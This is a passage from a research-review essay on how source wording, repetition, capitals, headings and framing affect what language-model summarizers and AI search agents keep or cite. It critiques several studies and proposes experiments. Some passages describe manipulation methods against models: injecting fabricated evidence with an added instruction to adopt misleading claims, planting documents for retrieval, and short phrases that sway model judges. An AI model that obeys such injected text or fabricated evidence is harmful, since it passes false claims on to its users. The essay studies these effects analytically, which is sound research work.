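Evron and Schneier's essay supports its advice with four claims about research. The first is that models "trained to reconstruct summary-style sentences" give such sentences too much weight. This description fits PEGASUS, a summarization model from 2020. Its developers removed important sentences from each training document and trained the model to regenerate them from the remaining text. They judged importance by how much wording a sentence shared with the rest of the document. This favors sentences typical of the document's content, and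 adding "the key takeaway is" doesn't make a sentence more typical. PEGASUS is also a specialized model, while most summaries are now written by general ones.

The second claim is about position. It holds that models rely too much on the beginning of news stories, which is true of some models. Ma cites a 2024 study by Chhabra and colleagues, who found fairly mild lead bias in GPT-3.5 Turbo and much more in other models, especially when the summary had to be very short. The GPT-3.5 Turbo result is hard to reconcile with the large drop that Thota and Nilizadeh measured for GPT-3.5.

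So is the third, that models give too much weight to the start and end of a transcript. Wan and colleagues found something similar on several datasets, but they measured faithfulness and used articles and sets of documents as sources. *PoSum-Bench* (Sun, Delphin-Poulat and colleagues, 2025), which appeared shortly after the essay, is a closer match because it presents a benchmark for position bias in summaries of conversations.

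The last claim, that models confuse embedded instructions with ordinary content, is about disguised commands. It would support using cue phrases only if ordinary labels work by resembling commands, a hypothesis the claim does not cover.

So none of the four claims is that adding a cue phrase to a source makes a summary more likely to include the point. The advice may still be right, but Evron and Schneier go too far when they write that research "confirms" it.

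### The missing experiment

Linguists also study discourse markers, which are words such as "however" and "therefore" that link statements, and boosters, which are words such as "clearly" that express certainty. *Disco-RAG* (2026) tested discourse markers in a small experiment. Llama-3.3-70B chose a connective for each pair of retrieved passages, then used these links to help answer questions about long documents. Its score rose only from 49.3 to 50.4, while a full analysis of how the passages related to each other raised it to 62.1. This is only weak evidence of how labels that call a point important affect summaries, because "however" does not mark importance and the score measured the quality of answers.

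*Salient Information Prompting to Steer Content in Prompt-based Abstractive Summarization* (2024) marked content as important in the prompt, which authors do not control. A separate model picked key phrases from the source, and the researchers prompted the summarizer to consider including them. They found that the summarizer could ignore a negation when the key phrase was something the source denied. In one chat, Jake wrote that there was no English class that day, and Mistral's summary said he was teaching it. If labels in a source have the same effect, a summary of "the key point is that we are not cutting the budget" might report a budget cut.

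To test labels directly, an experimenter could put the same statement at the same place in a transcript and change only its opening:

| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
| Plain | Legal needs two more weeks. |
| Control | The next thing is that legal needs two more weeks. |
| Cue phrase | The key takeaway is that legal needs two more weeks. |
| Opposite label | A minor detail is that legal needs two more weeks. |

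Each added opening has five words, so length should not explain a difference between the cue phrase and the control. The opposite label, "a minor detail", tests whether the model responds to the meaning. If that label also raises inclusion, any explicit introduction may do so. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) used a similar control in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* They added "Thanks for reading!" to the end of web page text to see how much an edit with almost no content could change a model's answer.

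Running all four versions under two prompts, one asking for key takeaways and one asking only for a summary, would help distinguish between the explanations. An effect only under the first prompt would point to matching, while an effect under both would suggest a learned association.

Such an experiment would need more transcripts than the 40 in the invented example. Suppose the cue phrase changes the outcome in 30% of transcripts, with twice as many gains as losses, for an inclusion effect of 10 percentage points. With one summary per version, the experimenter would need about 230 transcripts for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Generating several summaries per version would lower that number.

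### What models keep when space runs out

A label is only one of the things that affect whether a model keeps a point. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* examines which types of content models keep. The researchers had 13 models summarize abstracts of clinical trials and sections of scientific papers in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. Models with long enough context windows also summarized 90 meetings. The researchers varied the length because a model with less room should drop the least important information first.

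To compare summaries of different texts, the researchers had GPT-4o write questions that summaries of each kind of text tend to answer, such as which intervention a trial tested. They grouped questions with the same meaning, which left 21 for trials and 10 for meetings. Another model answered each question from the full text, and the researchers scored each summary by the share of the claims in each answer that the summary supported. If even short summaries answer a question, the information it asks for is salient.

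For clinical trials, the models included the study's focus and the medical condition even in 10-word summaries. They mostly included the study design and the statistical significance of the results only in summaries of 100 words or more. How often abstracts mentioned a type of information did not determine the priority the models gave it. For instance, only 26% of abstracts mentioned adverse effects, but summaries of those abstracts included them fairly consistently.

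Models from the same developer did not consistently agree with each other more than with other models. Newer and larger models agreed more with GPT-4o mini, so if one strong model keeps a point, there is a fair chance another will too. The models and the 18 human experts rated importance from 1 to 5. The table shows rank correlations averaged over the four kinds of text, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

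| | OLMo | Mixtral | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's ratings and what it kept | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Model's ratings and experts' ratings | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| What the model kept and experts' ratings | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

In the bottom row, the models hardly did better than the random baseline. Three physicians each gave a trial's statistical results the top score of 5. The summaries implied a score of only 2.5, although the models rated the same results 4 when asked. The mismatch was reversed for astrophysics papers, where the models nearly always kept the broader context of a study. The experts rated that context 2.4 on average, in some cases because a specialist would already know it.

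Part of the mismatch comes from the experts, whose ratings correlated with one another at 0.60 for meetings but only 0.16 for astrophysics. They also rated general kinds of information, and might have chosen differently if they had written summaries. But the match with the models was weak even where the experts agreed.

The researchers conclude that content selection is highly deterministic, since a model's ranking of the questions correlated at about 0.98 from one run to the next, but the random baseline scored 0.92 on the same test. Averaging over many documents makes almost any ranking look stable, so the agreement between runs on individual claims is a better guide to what happens to one speaker's statement.

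The study did not vary the wording of its sources, so it cannot show whether labels work. It does suggest that the kind of information matters a great deal. Calling a p-value the key takeaway may not get it into a 10-word summary. Authors might do better to include the result in a statement about their own study's main subject, which short summaries nearly always include.

### Rewording the important sentences

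In *Assessing LLMs for Zero-shot Abstractive Summarization Through the Lens of Relevance Paraphrasing*, Askari, Chhabra and colleagues (2024) changed the wording of the source text. For each sentence in a human-written reference summary, they found the most similar sentence in the article and had Llama 2 paraphrase it, leaving the rest of the article unchanged. For example, people who "were exposed to" Ebola in the original "encountered" it in the paraphrase. Four models then summarized both versions of thousands of news articles and Reddit posts, and the researchers compared the results with the reference summaries. This table shows how scores changed on the CNN and Daily Mail articles.

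| Model | ROUGE-2 | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | −21.2% | −0.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −23.7% | −0.7% |
| Mistral 7B | −27.7% | −0.5% |
| Dolly v2 7B | −31.7% | −5.8% |

Askari and colleagues conclude that the models "are not consistent summarizers" and that they lose important information after the paraphrase. The ROUGE-2 column is weak evidence for this because ROUGE-2 counts the pairs of adjacent words that a summary shares with the reference. If the summaries before and after the paraphrase both report the Ebola story, but the second uses "encountered" from the paraphrased article, its score falls although the content is the same. BERTScore, which allows for synonyms, hardly changed for three of the four models.

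A control experiment has the same problem. When the researchers paraphrased sentences that did not resemble the reference, Llama 2's ROUGE-2 score fell by only 3.6%, compared with 19.8% when they paraphrased the relevant sentences in the same sample. But the sentences that did not resemble the reference shared few word pairs with it to begin with.

The researchers also matched each summary sentence to the article sentence it most resembled and found that the models drew on different sentences after the paraphrase. This would be a real change in selection, though the matching again relied on shared words. The shift was much smaller when they repeated the experiment at temperature zero on a tenth of the data. They suggest the smaller sample could be responsible, but a smaller sample would normally make such results vary more.

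Human ratings come closer to measuring inclusion, because students scored from 1 to 5 how well each summary selected the important content. GPT-3.5's average fell from 4.38 to 3.72 on a set of BBC articles and from 4.40 to 3.92 on Reddit posts. The other three models' averages changed by less than 0.3, in both directions. A model update could also explain GPT-3.5's drop, because the researchers generated its original summaries in September 2023 and the paraphrased ones in December, and they note that OpenAI regularly updates its models. An update might also explain why GPT-3.5's word-overlap score (ROUGE-1) on the BBC articles rose by 16% after the paraphrase in the main experiment but fell by 3% at temperature zero.

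Rewording an important sentence may change whether a summary uses it, but authors can't draw a rule from these results about which wording to choose. Thota and Nilizadeh's paraphrasing results are consistent with this, since they varied widely from one chatbot to another.

### Relevance and signs of credibility

The best evidence that a label can influence a model comes from Wan, Wallace and Klein, although they studied answers to questions and not summaries. They gave a model a disputed question, such as whether aspartame causes cancer, and two paragraphs from real web pages, one supporting "yes" and one "no". The model had to answer using only those paragraphs. A paragraph's win rate is the share of its comparisons in which the model gives the answer it supports. For a paragraph that supports "yes",

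win rate = "yes" answers / comparisons with "no" paragraphs

Each paragraph was paired with at least five opposing paragraphs, and each pair appeared in both orders to cancel position bias. A paragraph paired with six others therefore had 12 comparisons, and if the model's output agreed with it in nine of them, its win rate was 75%.

The researchers then had an early Claude model edit the "yes" paragraphs. Some edits added features that make a text more credible to people, such as scientific references, extra information or an objective tone. Compared with the "Thanks for reading!" control, these edits made no difference or lowered the win rate. Making the text sound more confident did not help either. Edits that made the paragraph more relevant to the question raised the win rate significantly. One of these only added "The following text is about the question:" and the question itself at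 the top.

That sentence is a label. It names the topic without adding evidence, taking a side or calling anything important, but it still made the model more likely to agree with the paragraph. In a summarization task, the prompt takes the place of the question, so the closest equivalent is a phrase such as "the decision is" when the prompt asks for decisions. The result favors the idea that labels work by matching the prompt, but it does not directly support the idea that models have learned to trust claims of importance.

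The comparison is limited because a model that must answer yes or no has to favor one paragraph's answer, while a summarizer can include both. The models also dated from 2023. Similarity between paragraph and question correlated strongly with the win rate for every model except GPT-4, the strongest of them, so current models may be harder to influence in this way.

The finding on confidence means that a speaker's claim that "this will definitely save money" may be no more likely to appear in a summary than "this will probably save money". Experiments on AI search have since compared confident and hedged pages more directly. Confidence could also matter after the model has selected a point, because a summary may drop the word "probably".

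Credible wording seems to have a much stronger effect in *Steering LLM Viewpoints through Fabricated Evidence Injection* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers rewrote misleading statements with invented statistics, case studies and authoritative phrasing, and added an instruction to use the statements in relevant answers. GPT-4o rated how strongly the answers supported each statement, from 1 to 10. For statements about gender, the average score was 1.5 without the attack and 7.8 with it. Two methods of planting documents for a model to retrieve scored only 2.3 and 2.8 with the same added instruction.

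The wording made far less difference for misinformation about brands, where the fabricated evidence scored 9.0 and the planted documents scored 8.2 and 8.7. A likely reason is that models tend to reject prejudiced statements, and fake evidence helps to overcome this. A claim that a project is on schedule doesn't trigger this rejection, so the brand result is probably the better guide to meetings and ordinary web pages.

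The researchers also removed the instruction and supplied the fabricated evidence as plain context, as an author who controls only the source would have to do. The effect was weaker because the models treated the text as something to quote and did not adopt its view. Even so, a summary that faithfully attributes a false claim to its source still spreads the claim. The weaker effect suggests that models respond differently to content and instructions, even if they cannot always tell them apart.

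Some very short phrases sway language models that act as judges by grading or comparing texts. *Blind to the Human Touch* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Raina and colleagues (2024) and Zhao and colleagues (2025) in which adding "informative" or "solution:" to a text influenced the judge. Both phrases match the task, since a judge might have to grade how informative a text is, and a correct answer might begin with "solution:". The effect resembles that of putting the question at the top of a web page.

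However, a judge grades a whole text, while a summarizer chooses among its parts. The finding would therefore apply most directly to a notetaker that has a model score each statement before writing the summary. It also suggests a risk for experimenters, since a model might grade a summary more generously when the summary copies the words "key takeaway" from its source. Checking whether the summary supports specific claims is safer than asking a model how well it covers the point.

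### Repetition

Repeating a point, unlike labeling it as important, increases how much of the source is about that point. Repetition can also be a genuine sign of importance. If three people in a meeting raise the same problem, a good summary should probably mention it.

There is reasonably good evidence that things mentioned more often tend to be more important. *What makes an entity salient in discourse?* (2025) examined which features of a text predict how important each person, place or thing in it is. The number of mentions was among the best predictors in the study's more complex statistical model, ahead of grammatical role and order in the text. But this is a correlation, and importance may cause the mentions, since people talk more about what matters. The finding also applies to people, places and things, not to claims about them. If people in a meeting mention a supplier 20 times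 but say only once that it caused the delay, the repetition might get the supplier into the summary without that claim.

The clinical trial finding that common information was not necessarily salient does not contradict this, because that study counted how many abstracts contained a kind of information, not how often a single abstract repeated it.

How repetition works probably depends on the design of the notetaker. The Microsoft prototype that Asthana and colleagues described classifies each utterance separately, with some context around it. If a statement has probability p of selection each time and the decisions are independent, then after k repetitions the chance that the system selects it at least once is

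1 − (1 − p)^k

If each mention of a point independently had a 30% chance of being selected for the summary, saying it three times would raise the chance that at least one mention is selected to 66%. Real decisions are not independent, however, and a classifier that reacts only to the words would give all three copies the same label, so repetition would achieve nothing. The true gain should lie between these extremes, and it would be larger if the speaker rephrased the point or raised it in different parts of the discussion.

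A single large model processes all the copies together, so the formula does not apply. Repetition could still help by placing the point at several positions, one of which might be favorable. Training like that of PEGASUS could also favor repeated content, because its developers counted a sentence as important if it shared wording with the rest of the document. Neither possibility has been tested directly. A summary usually mentions a point only once, so any gain is limited.

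Repetition can also happen outside the meeting. In the richest version of *OSynth*, the model receives a digest of recent workspace emails along with the agenda title and the transcript. Someone who emails a point beforehand and then says it once in the meeting may have put it in the model's input twice.

An experiment on repetition needs a different control from one on labels, because three copies of a statement take up more space and more positions than one. The experimenter could compare a transcript that contains the statement in three places with three others that each contain it in only one of those places and have neutral sentences of equal length in the other two. If the repeated version did no better than the best of the three single placements, position could explain the gain.

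## Capital letters, headings and lists

Writers, unlike speakers, can use emphasis markers, which are visible signs of importance such as capitals, bold type, headings and bulleted lists. Most summarizers work from text rather than the page as it appears on screen, so a marker can only have an effect if it is still there when the text reaches the model.

### What reaches the model

Vocal stress is the nearest spoken equivalent of bold type, but an ordinary transcript doesn't record it. Emphasis markers are therefore mostly useful to people who write reports, emails and web pages.

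A web page marks bold words, headings and lists with HTML tags. Before a model reads the page, an extraction program usually removes the tags, along with menus and advertisements. Some programs produce plain text, while others produce Markdown, a light notation for formatting.

| Marker | In plain text | In Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Survive | Survive |
| Bold | Disappears | Double asterisks around the words |
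| Heading | Becomes a bare line, or disappears | Number signs before the line |
| List | Depends on the program | A hyphen, asterisk or number before each item |

Capitals are the safest marker because they are part of the text itself, except where a page's style sheet displays lower-case text as capitals.

Whether the other markers reach a model depends on choices that authors cannot see. According to *SWEb* (2024), the plain-text files offered by Common Crawl, a public web archive, lack all headings, text styles and bullet lists. The SWEb dataset instead uses Markdown converted from the original HTML. Freeburg (2026), in *The Announcement Carries the Cue*, traced similar choices in training text. By default, the extraction library trafilatura writes list markers but no heading marks. The developers of C4, a large training corpus, kept only lines that ended in sentence punctuation, which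 deleted the headings. Some designers of retrieval systems try to keep more. The extractor in *An Index-based Approach for Efficient and Effective Web Content Extraction* (2025) preserves inline formatting tags, and *HtmlRAG* (2024) argues for giving the model HTML because plain text loses information.

The best figures for AI search come from *CITECHOICE* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026), which archived 1,750 page texts that the search service Exa had returned to an AI agent. Markdown-style headings appeared in 93.2% of the texts, list markers in 76.6% and table-like rows in 21.3%, but typography and visual layout were gone. These percentages count texts that had at least some of each structure, so they don't show how many of a page's original headings survived.

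PDF files are harder, because many store a heading only as larger or heavier type, and the parser has to infer that it is a heading. *ParseBench* (Zhang, Acosta and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 ways of converting business documents and found that specialized parsers often did poorly on meaningful formatting such as bold and strikethrough. In *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a harder follow-up, the ten best systems overall scored between 78.7 and 93.6 out of 100 on formatting. The top-scoring parser belongs to LlamaIndex, the company that built both benchmarks, but Claude Opus 5.5 scored 89.4 without a specialized parser. A good current system therefore keeps most formatting, though an author rarely knows which system will process a file.

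A heading may still work after it loses its notation, because a short line on its own seems to be enough to signal a new section. Freeburg tested how well five models, with 0.6 to 8.2 billion parameters, predicted the prose that followed a heading. Deleting the heading made the prose harder to predict, but changing only the notation made no measurable difference. The models were predicting text, not summarizing it, so the result is only weak evidence of which sections a summary would favor.

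### Capitals draw attention

Capitals change the tokens a model receives. Llama 3 handles "running" as one token but splits "RUNNING" into "RUN" and "NING". It splits "unbelievably" into three tokens and "UNBELIEVABLY" into six. The model has to learn from its training data that the lowercase and uppercase sequences represent the same word, and it could also learn that people tend to capitalize what they consider important.

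*Attention is Case-Sensitive* (Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) examined the effect in 13 models. Seven were ordinary language models, two were reasoning models (which write out intermediate steps before they answer), and four could also process images. The researchers changed only letter case. The nine text models mainly answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge, and questions about passages from SQuADv2, a reading test.

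In each item, the researchers put the correct answer in a different case from the rest of the text. They measured the share of attention the answer received in the model's final layer, just before the model began its response. In Qwen2.5 7B, this share averaged about 4.2% with ordinary case. Putting the answer in capitals and everything else in lower case raised it by 2.05 percentage points, or about half. Alternating case ("aLtErNaTiNg") raised it by 2.75 points. Title case, which capitalizes only the first letter of each word, usually added less than 0.4 points.

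The table shows accuracy on MMLU-Pro for four of the models, with the correct answer's share of attention in brackets. In the second and third columns of figures, the rest of the text is in lower case.

| Model | Ordinary case | Answer in capitals | Answer in alternating case | Answer in lower case, rest in capitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.6% (1.7%) | 44.4% (2.2%) | 21.1% (2.7%) | 29.0% (1.7%) |
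| Mistral 7B | 29.8% (2.0%) | 45.1% (3.7%) | 22.0% (3.5%) | 28.4% (2.3%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.1% (3.7%) | 41.7% (5.0%) | 32.6% (5.9%) | 36.9% (3.9%) |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 52.7% (3.6%) | 61.8% (4.6%) | 52.9% (5.3%) | 51.6% (3.7%) |

More attention did not reliably mean higher accuracy. Alternating case drew more attention than capitals in three of these four models, but accuracy was much lower. Averaged over the three tasks, alternating case lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 14 points. The reversed condition, in the last column, lowered accuracy in all seven ordinary models by 0.6 to 4.3 points, although in six of them the answer received as much attention as before or slightly more.

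The gains from capitals are less impressive than they look, because only the correct option was capitalized. A model that tends to pick whichever option looks different would answer correctly. To check for this, the researchers could have capitalized a single wrong option. If the model then chose that option more often, the capitals would be steering it regardless of the truth, which is the effect an author trying to influence a summary wants.

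The reading test is closer to summarization, since the model has to find the answer in running text. Capitalizing only the answer raised the seven ordinary models' scores by between 0 and 2.6 points. Qwen2.5 14B gained the most, but it gained nearly as much (2.3 points) when the first letter of every word in the input was capitalized, which doesn't single out the answer. The published scores also move in steps of about 0.85 points, which implies that the test had only about 118 questions. These differences could therefore easily be due to chance.

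Dillitzer and colleagues also ran a test with no correct answer. They took 500 neutral sentences and asked Qwen2.5 7B which single word had received its "primary focus". It named the word the researchers had chosen 12.6% of the time when that word was in ordinary case and 93.0% of the time when it was in capitals. So the model can tell which word stands out. But asking about its primary focus is practically asking for that word, unlike asking for a summary.

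### Attention and use

The result of one attention step is roughly

output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

where a is the weight on each token and v is the information taken from it. A token with a weight of 0.10 and a value of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the output, while one with a weight of 0.02 and a value of 1 adds 0.02, twice as much. Real values are long lists of numbers, and a model has many such steps in parallel and in sequence, so later steps can amplify or cancel what an earlier one added. A high weight is therefore no proof that the model used the token in its answer. To show that, an experimenter has to change the token and see whether the answer changes.

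The weights also add up to 1, so extra attention to one phrase means less for the others. Dillitzer and colleagues suggest that this is partly why alternating case harms accuracy. In one part of Qwen2.5 7B, alternating case raised the target's share of attention by 18.9 points, leaving less for the context.

Some of the increase may come from how they measured attention. They added up the weights on all the tokens in the answer, and capitals often split a word into more tokens. This might explain why putting the entire text in capitals, which makes nothing stand out, still raised the answer's share by 1.16 points. They report a check on sentences whose token IDs did not change, but identical token IDs would give the model identical input, so they probably matched the number of tokens instead. In that check, capitals added only 0.54 points, although short sentences generally showed smaller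 shifts.

The two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B-Thinking and gpt-oss-20B, appeared much less sensitive. Attention to the target rose by at most 0.23 points, and accuracy usually changed by less than half a point. Dillitzer and colleagues propose that a reasoning model restates the problem in its own words as it thinks, which removes the original capitals. This explanation is plausible for the final answer, but it cannot explain the attention result, because they measured attention before the model had written anything.

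Both results have simpler explanations. The target's share of attention in these models started at about 0.4% on MMLU-Pro, so even a large proportional increase would be only a fraction of a percentage point. In Qwen3, alternating case raised the share from 0.4% to 0.6%, proportionally about as much as in Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen3's accuracy on MMLU-Pro was 3.7% and gpt-oss's was 0.3%, far below what guessing would achieve. The most likely cause is that the scoring did not pick up their answers properly. If so, changing the capitalization could not have made much difference to the scores. It is still unclear whether reasoning protects a model from the effect of capitals, which matters because many current models reason before they answer.

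When testing models that process images, the researchers changed the case of a description but not the picture. Unusual case shifted the models' attention from the picture to the text, and here the reasoning models shifted more than the others. The effect of capitals varies with the task, and none of these tasks was summarization.

### Emphasis can change the meaning

Capitals and bold type can also change what a sentence means. "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" means that the teacher received nothing else, while "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" means that nobody else received one. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) tested whether models understand this, using 282 pairs of sentences that differed only in which word was emphasized. A short context made one sentence of each pair the better choice. Pasternak marked the emphasis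 in eight ways, including capitals, underlining, and bold and italics in both HTML and Markdown.

All 17 models, with 0.6 to 35 billion parameters, gave the better sentence a higher probability more often than chance. The best result, 95.3%, came from asking Gemma 4 31B directly which sentence suited the context. The models still did better than chance when Pasternak replaced the usual markers with random symbols, as in "$:#book#:$".

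This is better evidence than attention weights that models use emphasis, because it appears in their choices. It also suggests a risk for authors. An author who writes "LEGAL needs two more weeks" to make the delay stand out also implies that the other departments are ready, and a summary might report that as fact. Pasternak did not test summaries, so how often this happens is unknown.

### Structured pages and citations

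Selvam and Ghosh studied headings and lists in a more realistic setting. They gave 130 everyday questions to an agent built on GPT-5.4, which ran its own web searches and wrote answers with citations. They archived every conversation, which let them later change one page, keep everything else the same, and have the model write the final answer again.

From these conversations the researchers selected 113 pairs of pages. Both pages in a pair came from the same search, and a checking model had found a quotation in each that supported the same fact. A human reviewer later confirmed 103 of the pairs. A language model rewrote one page in each pair, the target, once in continuous prose and once with headings, short paragraphs and lists or tables. The two versions had to contain the same claims, and they averaged 583 and 581 words. Each version appeared once above the competing page and once below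 it, which produced 452 answers. Some questions concerned the same fact, so the researchers averaged their results, which left 89 independent groups.

The version with headings and lists received 0.50 more citations per answer (95% interval 0.20 to 0.84) than the prose version, which averaged 2.69. The competing page lost almost no citations, and the total number of citations did not rise. In one example, two State Department pages said that some countries require six months of remaining passport validity. GPT-5.4 cited the target page three or four times when the page had headings and lists, and never when it was in prose. The model cited the competing page every time.

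Structure had a less certain effect on whether GPT-5.4 cited the target at all. It raised the citation rate by an estimated 4.5 percentage points, with an interval from −1.4 to 10.4. The structured version did better in 18 groups, prose did better in 10, and the other 61 showed no difference. The experiment was too small to reliably detect an effect below about 8.5 points, so a modest benefit is still possible.

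Both figures measure citations, not whether the answer includes a fact. In a follow-up analysis, Selvam and Ghosh had a model check whether the answers stated the facts that both pages supported. Structure changed this by only 0.8 points (−1.7 to 3.2). The answers contained much the same shared information but cited the structured page more. The extra citations matter to a publisher who wants visitors, but much less to someone who wants a particular point to reach the reader. However, the competing page always supplied the same fact, so formatting might matter more for a point that appears on only one page.

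The rewriting also changed some of the wording, as only 36% of the sentences in the structured version appeared word for word in the prose version. Headings add words that name the topic, which could make a model more likely to side with a page. Wan, Wallace and Klein found that stating the question at the top of a page had this effect.

To test layout alone, Selvam and Ghosh took the prose version and put each sentence on its own line with a list marker, keeping every word in order. Across all 113 pairs, this raised the chance of a citation by 6.7 percentage points (1.1 to 12.4). But in the 30 groups they chose for repeat runs, the effect was −1.7 points in the original answers and −8.3 in new ones. List markers alone therefore have no dependable effect. *What Gets Cited* (2026) also found that formatting-only changes mattered little in its simpler two-source tests.

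### Rank and random variation

In the same experiment, ordinary observation suggested a much larger effect of position than a controlled test did. In the original searches, GPT-5.4 cited 85.1% of pages that initially appeared in first place and 42.8% of those that initially appeared in fifth, a gap of 42.3 points. Much of that gap could exist because search engines put better pages first. When the researchers swapped the two pages in a pair and changed nothing else, the citation rate was 7.9 points higher in the higher position, a difference that was not significant after correction for multiple tests. In a separate check on 56 other pairs, the difference was 0.0 points (−5.4 to 5.4).

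The comparison is inexact because a typical swap moved a page only about two places. For the ten pairs where the target moved between first and fifth place, the estimate was 30 points, with an interval from 0 to 60. But in the separate check, nine pairs where the target moved just as far showed no effect. Even if a publisher sees that AI answers mostly cite top-ranked pages, a higher rank may not give a weaker page the same advantage.

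Answers also varied considerably at random, even at a low temperature of 0.2. When the model generated 120 of them again from identical input, 15% switched between citing the target and not citing it, and only 61.7% had the same number of citations as before. The average effect was much steadier. In the 30 groups with repeat runs, structure added 0.54 citations the first time and 0.55 the second.

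Selvam and Ghosh estimate that this randomness accounts for 45% of the variance in the measured effects on whether the model cited the target. Averaging two runs of every answer would therefore cut the total variance by about 22%, and adding more runs could cut it by at most 45%.

### Formatting within a single document

Experiments on formatting in single-document summaries are scarce. *Enhancing Abstractive Summarization of Scientific Papers Using Structure Information* (2025) comes closest. It tested how well the model Longformer summarized scientific papers with all section headings removed, and then with the original headings restored. On papers from PubMed, the headings raised ROUGE-2, the word-pair score, from 17.75 to 19.25. ROUGE-1, which counts single words, rose only slightly, from 43.72 to 44.08.

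Headings may have helped Longformer find the methods, results and conclusions that a scientific abstract normally covers. But the scores are for the whole summary, so they cannot show whether giving a fact its own heading helps. Longformer is also an older model that researchers usually train for one task, and it may have learned to use headings differently from a general chat model.

People are already building tools around these markers. A program in *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) adds a summary box to a web page, with the key takeaway in bold. Another moves buried information to the top under a label that suits the genre, such as "Key Findings" for a research paper or "TL;DR" for a blog. Each edit changes several things at once, so even if it works, nobody can tell whether the bold type helped.

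A cleaner experiment would keep the words and their order fixed. The experimenter could present one sentence in a report as plain text, in bold, in capitals, or as a list item, and count how often its point appears in the summary of each version. Putting a different sentence in bold would test whether emphasis on one point pushes others out. If a report has 12 bold sentences and the summary has room for four, bold alone can't determine which ones are included, so the experimenter should also vary how many sentences have the marker. Before running the experiment, the experimenter should check that the markers are still in the extracted text.

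## Slanted wording and lost caveats

A summary can include an author's point and still change how readers understand it, for example by dropping a "probably" or turning praise into neutral description. Framing is the use of emphasis, omission and loaded wording to make readers interpret the facts in a particular way. A summary can preserve an author's framing, neutralize it or strengthen it.

Suppose a project lead uses Evron and Schneier's example sentence to tell a meeting that what matters is "the efficiency gains, not the temporary cost overrun". Here are three invented summaries.

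| Summary | Cost overrun | Speaker's framing |
|---|---|---|
| The project is making the team more efficient. | Lost | Strengthened, because only the good news is left |
| The project is making the team more efficient but is over budget. | Kept, without "temporary" | Lost |
| The project lead considers the efficiency gains more important than a temporary cost overrun. | Kept | Kept, as the speaker's opinion |

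A test that only checked for the efficiency gains would score all three summaries the same. The speaker would presumably like the first best, but the contrast is risky because it mentions the overrun, which might not have come up otherwise, and a summary like the second draws attention to it. A fair test would compare the contrast with a plain sentence containing the same facts, such as "We have efficiency gains and a temporary cost overrun", and count how often the summary mentions the overrun. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

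### Drift and steering

If the overrun is missing from the summary, the speaker's wording may not be the reason. Summarizers can change a text's tone however it is worded. This is called drift, while steering is the difference the author's wording makes. To separate the two, an experimenter can compare a plain and a slanted version of the source, using the same paired design as for cue phrases, but has to rate both versions and their summaries on one scale. The scale in this invented example rates how favorable a text is to the project, from 0 to 10.

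| | Source | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Plain version | 5 | 6 |
| Slanted version | 8 | 7.5 |

The summary of the plain version is one point more favorable than its source, which is drift. The slanted version gets a summary 1.5 points more favorable than the plain version does, which is steering. The share of the slant that survives is

(slanted summary − plain summary) / (slanted source − plain source)

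Here the share is 1.5 / 3, or half. It would be 0 if the summarizer had neutralized the slant and above 1 if the summarizer had amplified it. An experimenter with only the slanted version would see a drop from 8 to 7.5 and might conclude that nearly all of the slant survived.

Most studies of framing use only one version of each source, so they can show how summaries differ from their sources but not how much the author's wording contributed to those differences.

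### Changes in tone

*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan et al., 2025) used the same 2,000 news interviews and Amazon reviews that showed a slight lead bias. GPT-4o mini labeled each text and its summaries as positive, neutral or negative, and the researchers counted how often a summary's label differed from that of its source text.

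| Model | Interviews: label changed | Reviews: label changed | Reviews: positive became neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 24.8% | 16.0% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.9% | 14.5% | 6.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.1% | 14.9% | 6.2% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 26.2% | 34.5% | 21.2% |

In reviews, the most common change was a loss of praise. Among interviews, 8.9% to 13.1% went from negative to neutral and 7.3% to 8.6% from neutral to negative. Reversals between positive and negative were rare, at under 1% of interviews and at most 4% of reviews.

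The judge's errors could account for some of these changes. In a check on 500 reviews, GPT-4o mini's labels matched the customers' star ratings 92% of the time. If it mislabeled 8% of texts at random, a source and its summary would get different labels about 15% of the time (2 × 0.92 × 0.08) even if the tone never changed. Three of the four models had about that rate on reviews. The judge's errors should account for less than this in practice, because an ambiguous review probably has an ambiguous summary, so errors on the two are not independent. But only Phi-3 Mini's result on reviews is clearly too high to explain this way.

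A changed label is not always a mistake. In one example, a customer liked several things about a tablet but was returning it because of its limited storage. The judge labeled the review neutral and GPT-3.5's summary negative. The summary left out that the tablet was light and attractive, but its negative tone seems reasonable because the customer was returning the tablet.

In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) compared models with human writers, collecting 15,499 summaries of BBC articles by 27 systems and having three OpenAI models vote on whether each summary framed its story. One human-written summary reported that, according to a study, donkey, water buffalo and goat meat had been sold as burgers and sausages in South Africa. A system's summary of the same article described a "growing scandal".

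Experts labeled 320 of the machine-written summaries to check the jury. Agreement was fairly good, with a kappa of 0.616 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The experts saw framing in 77.8% of the summaries that the jury had called framed and in 16.3% of those it had called unframed. Pastorino and Moosavi used these figures to correct the jury's totals:

framing rate = 0.778 × share called framed + 0.163 × share called unframed

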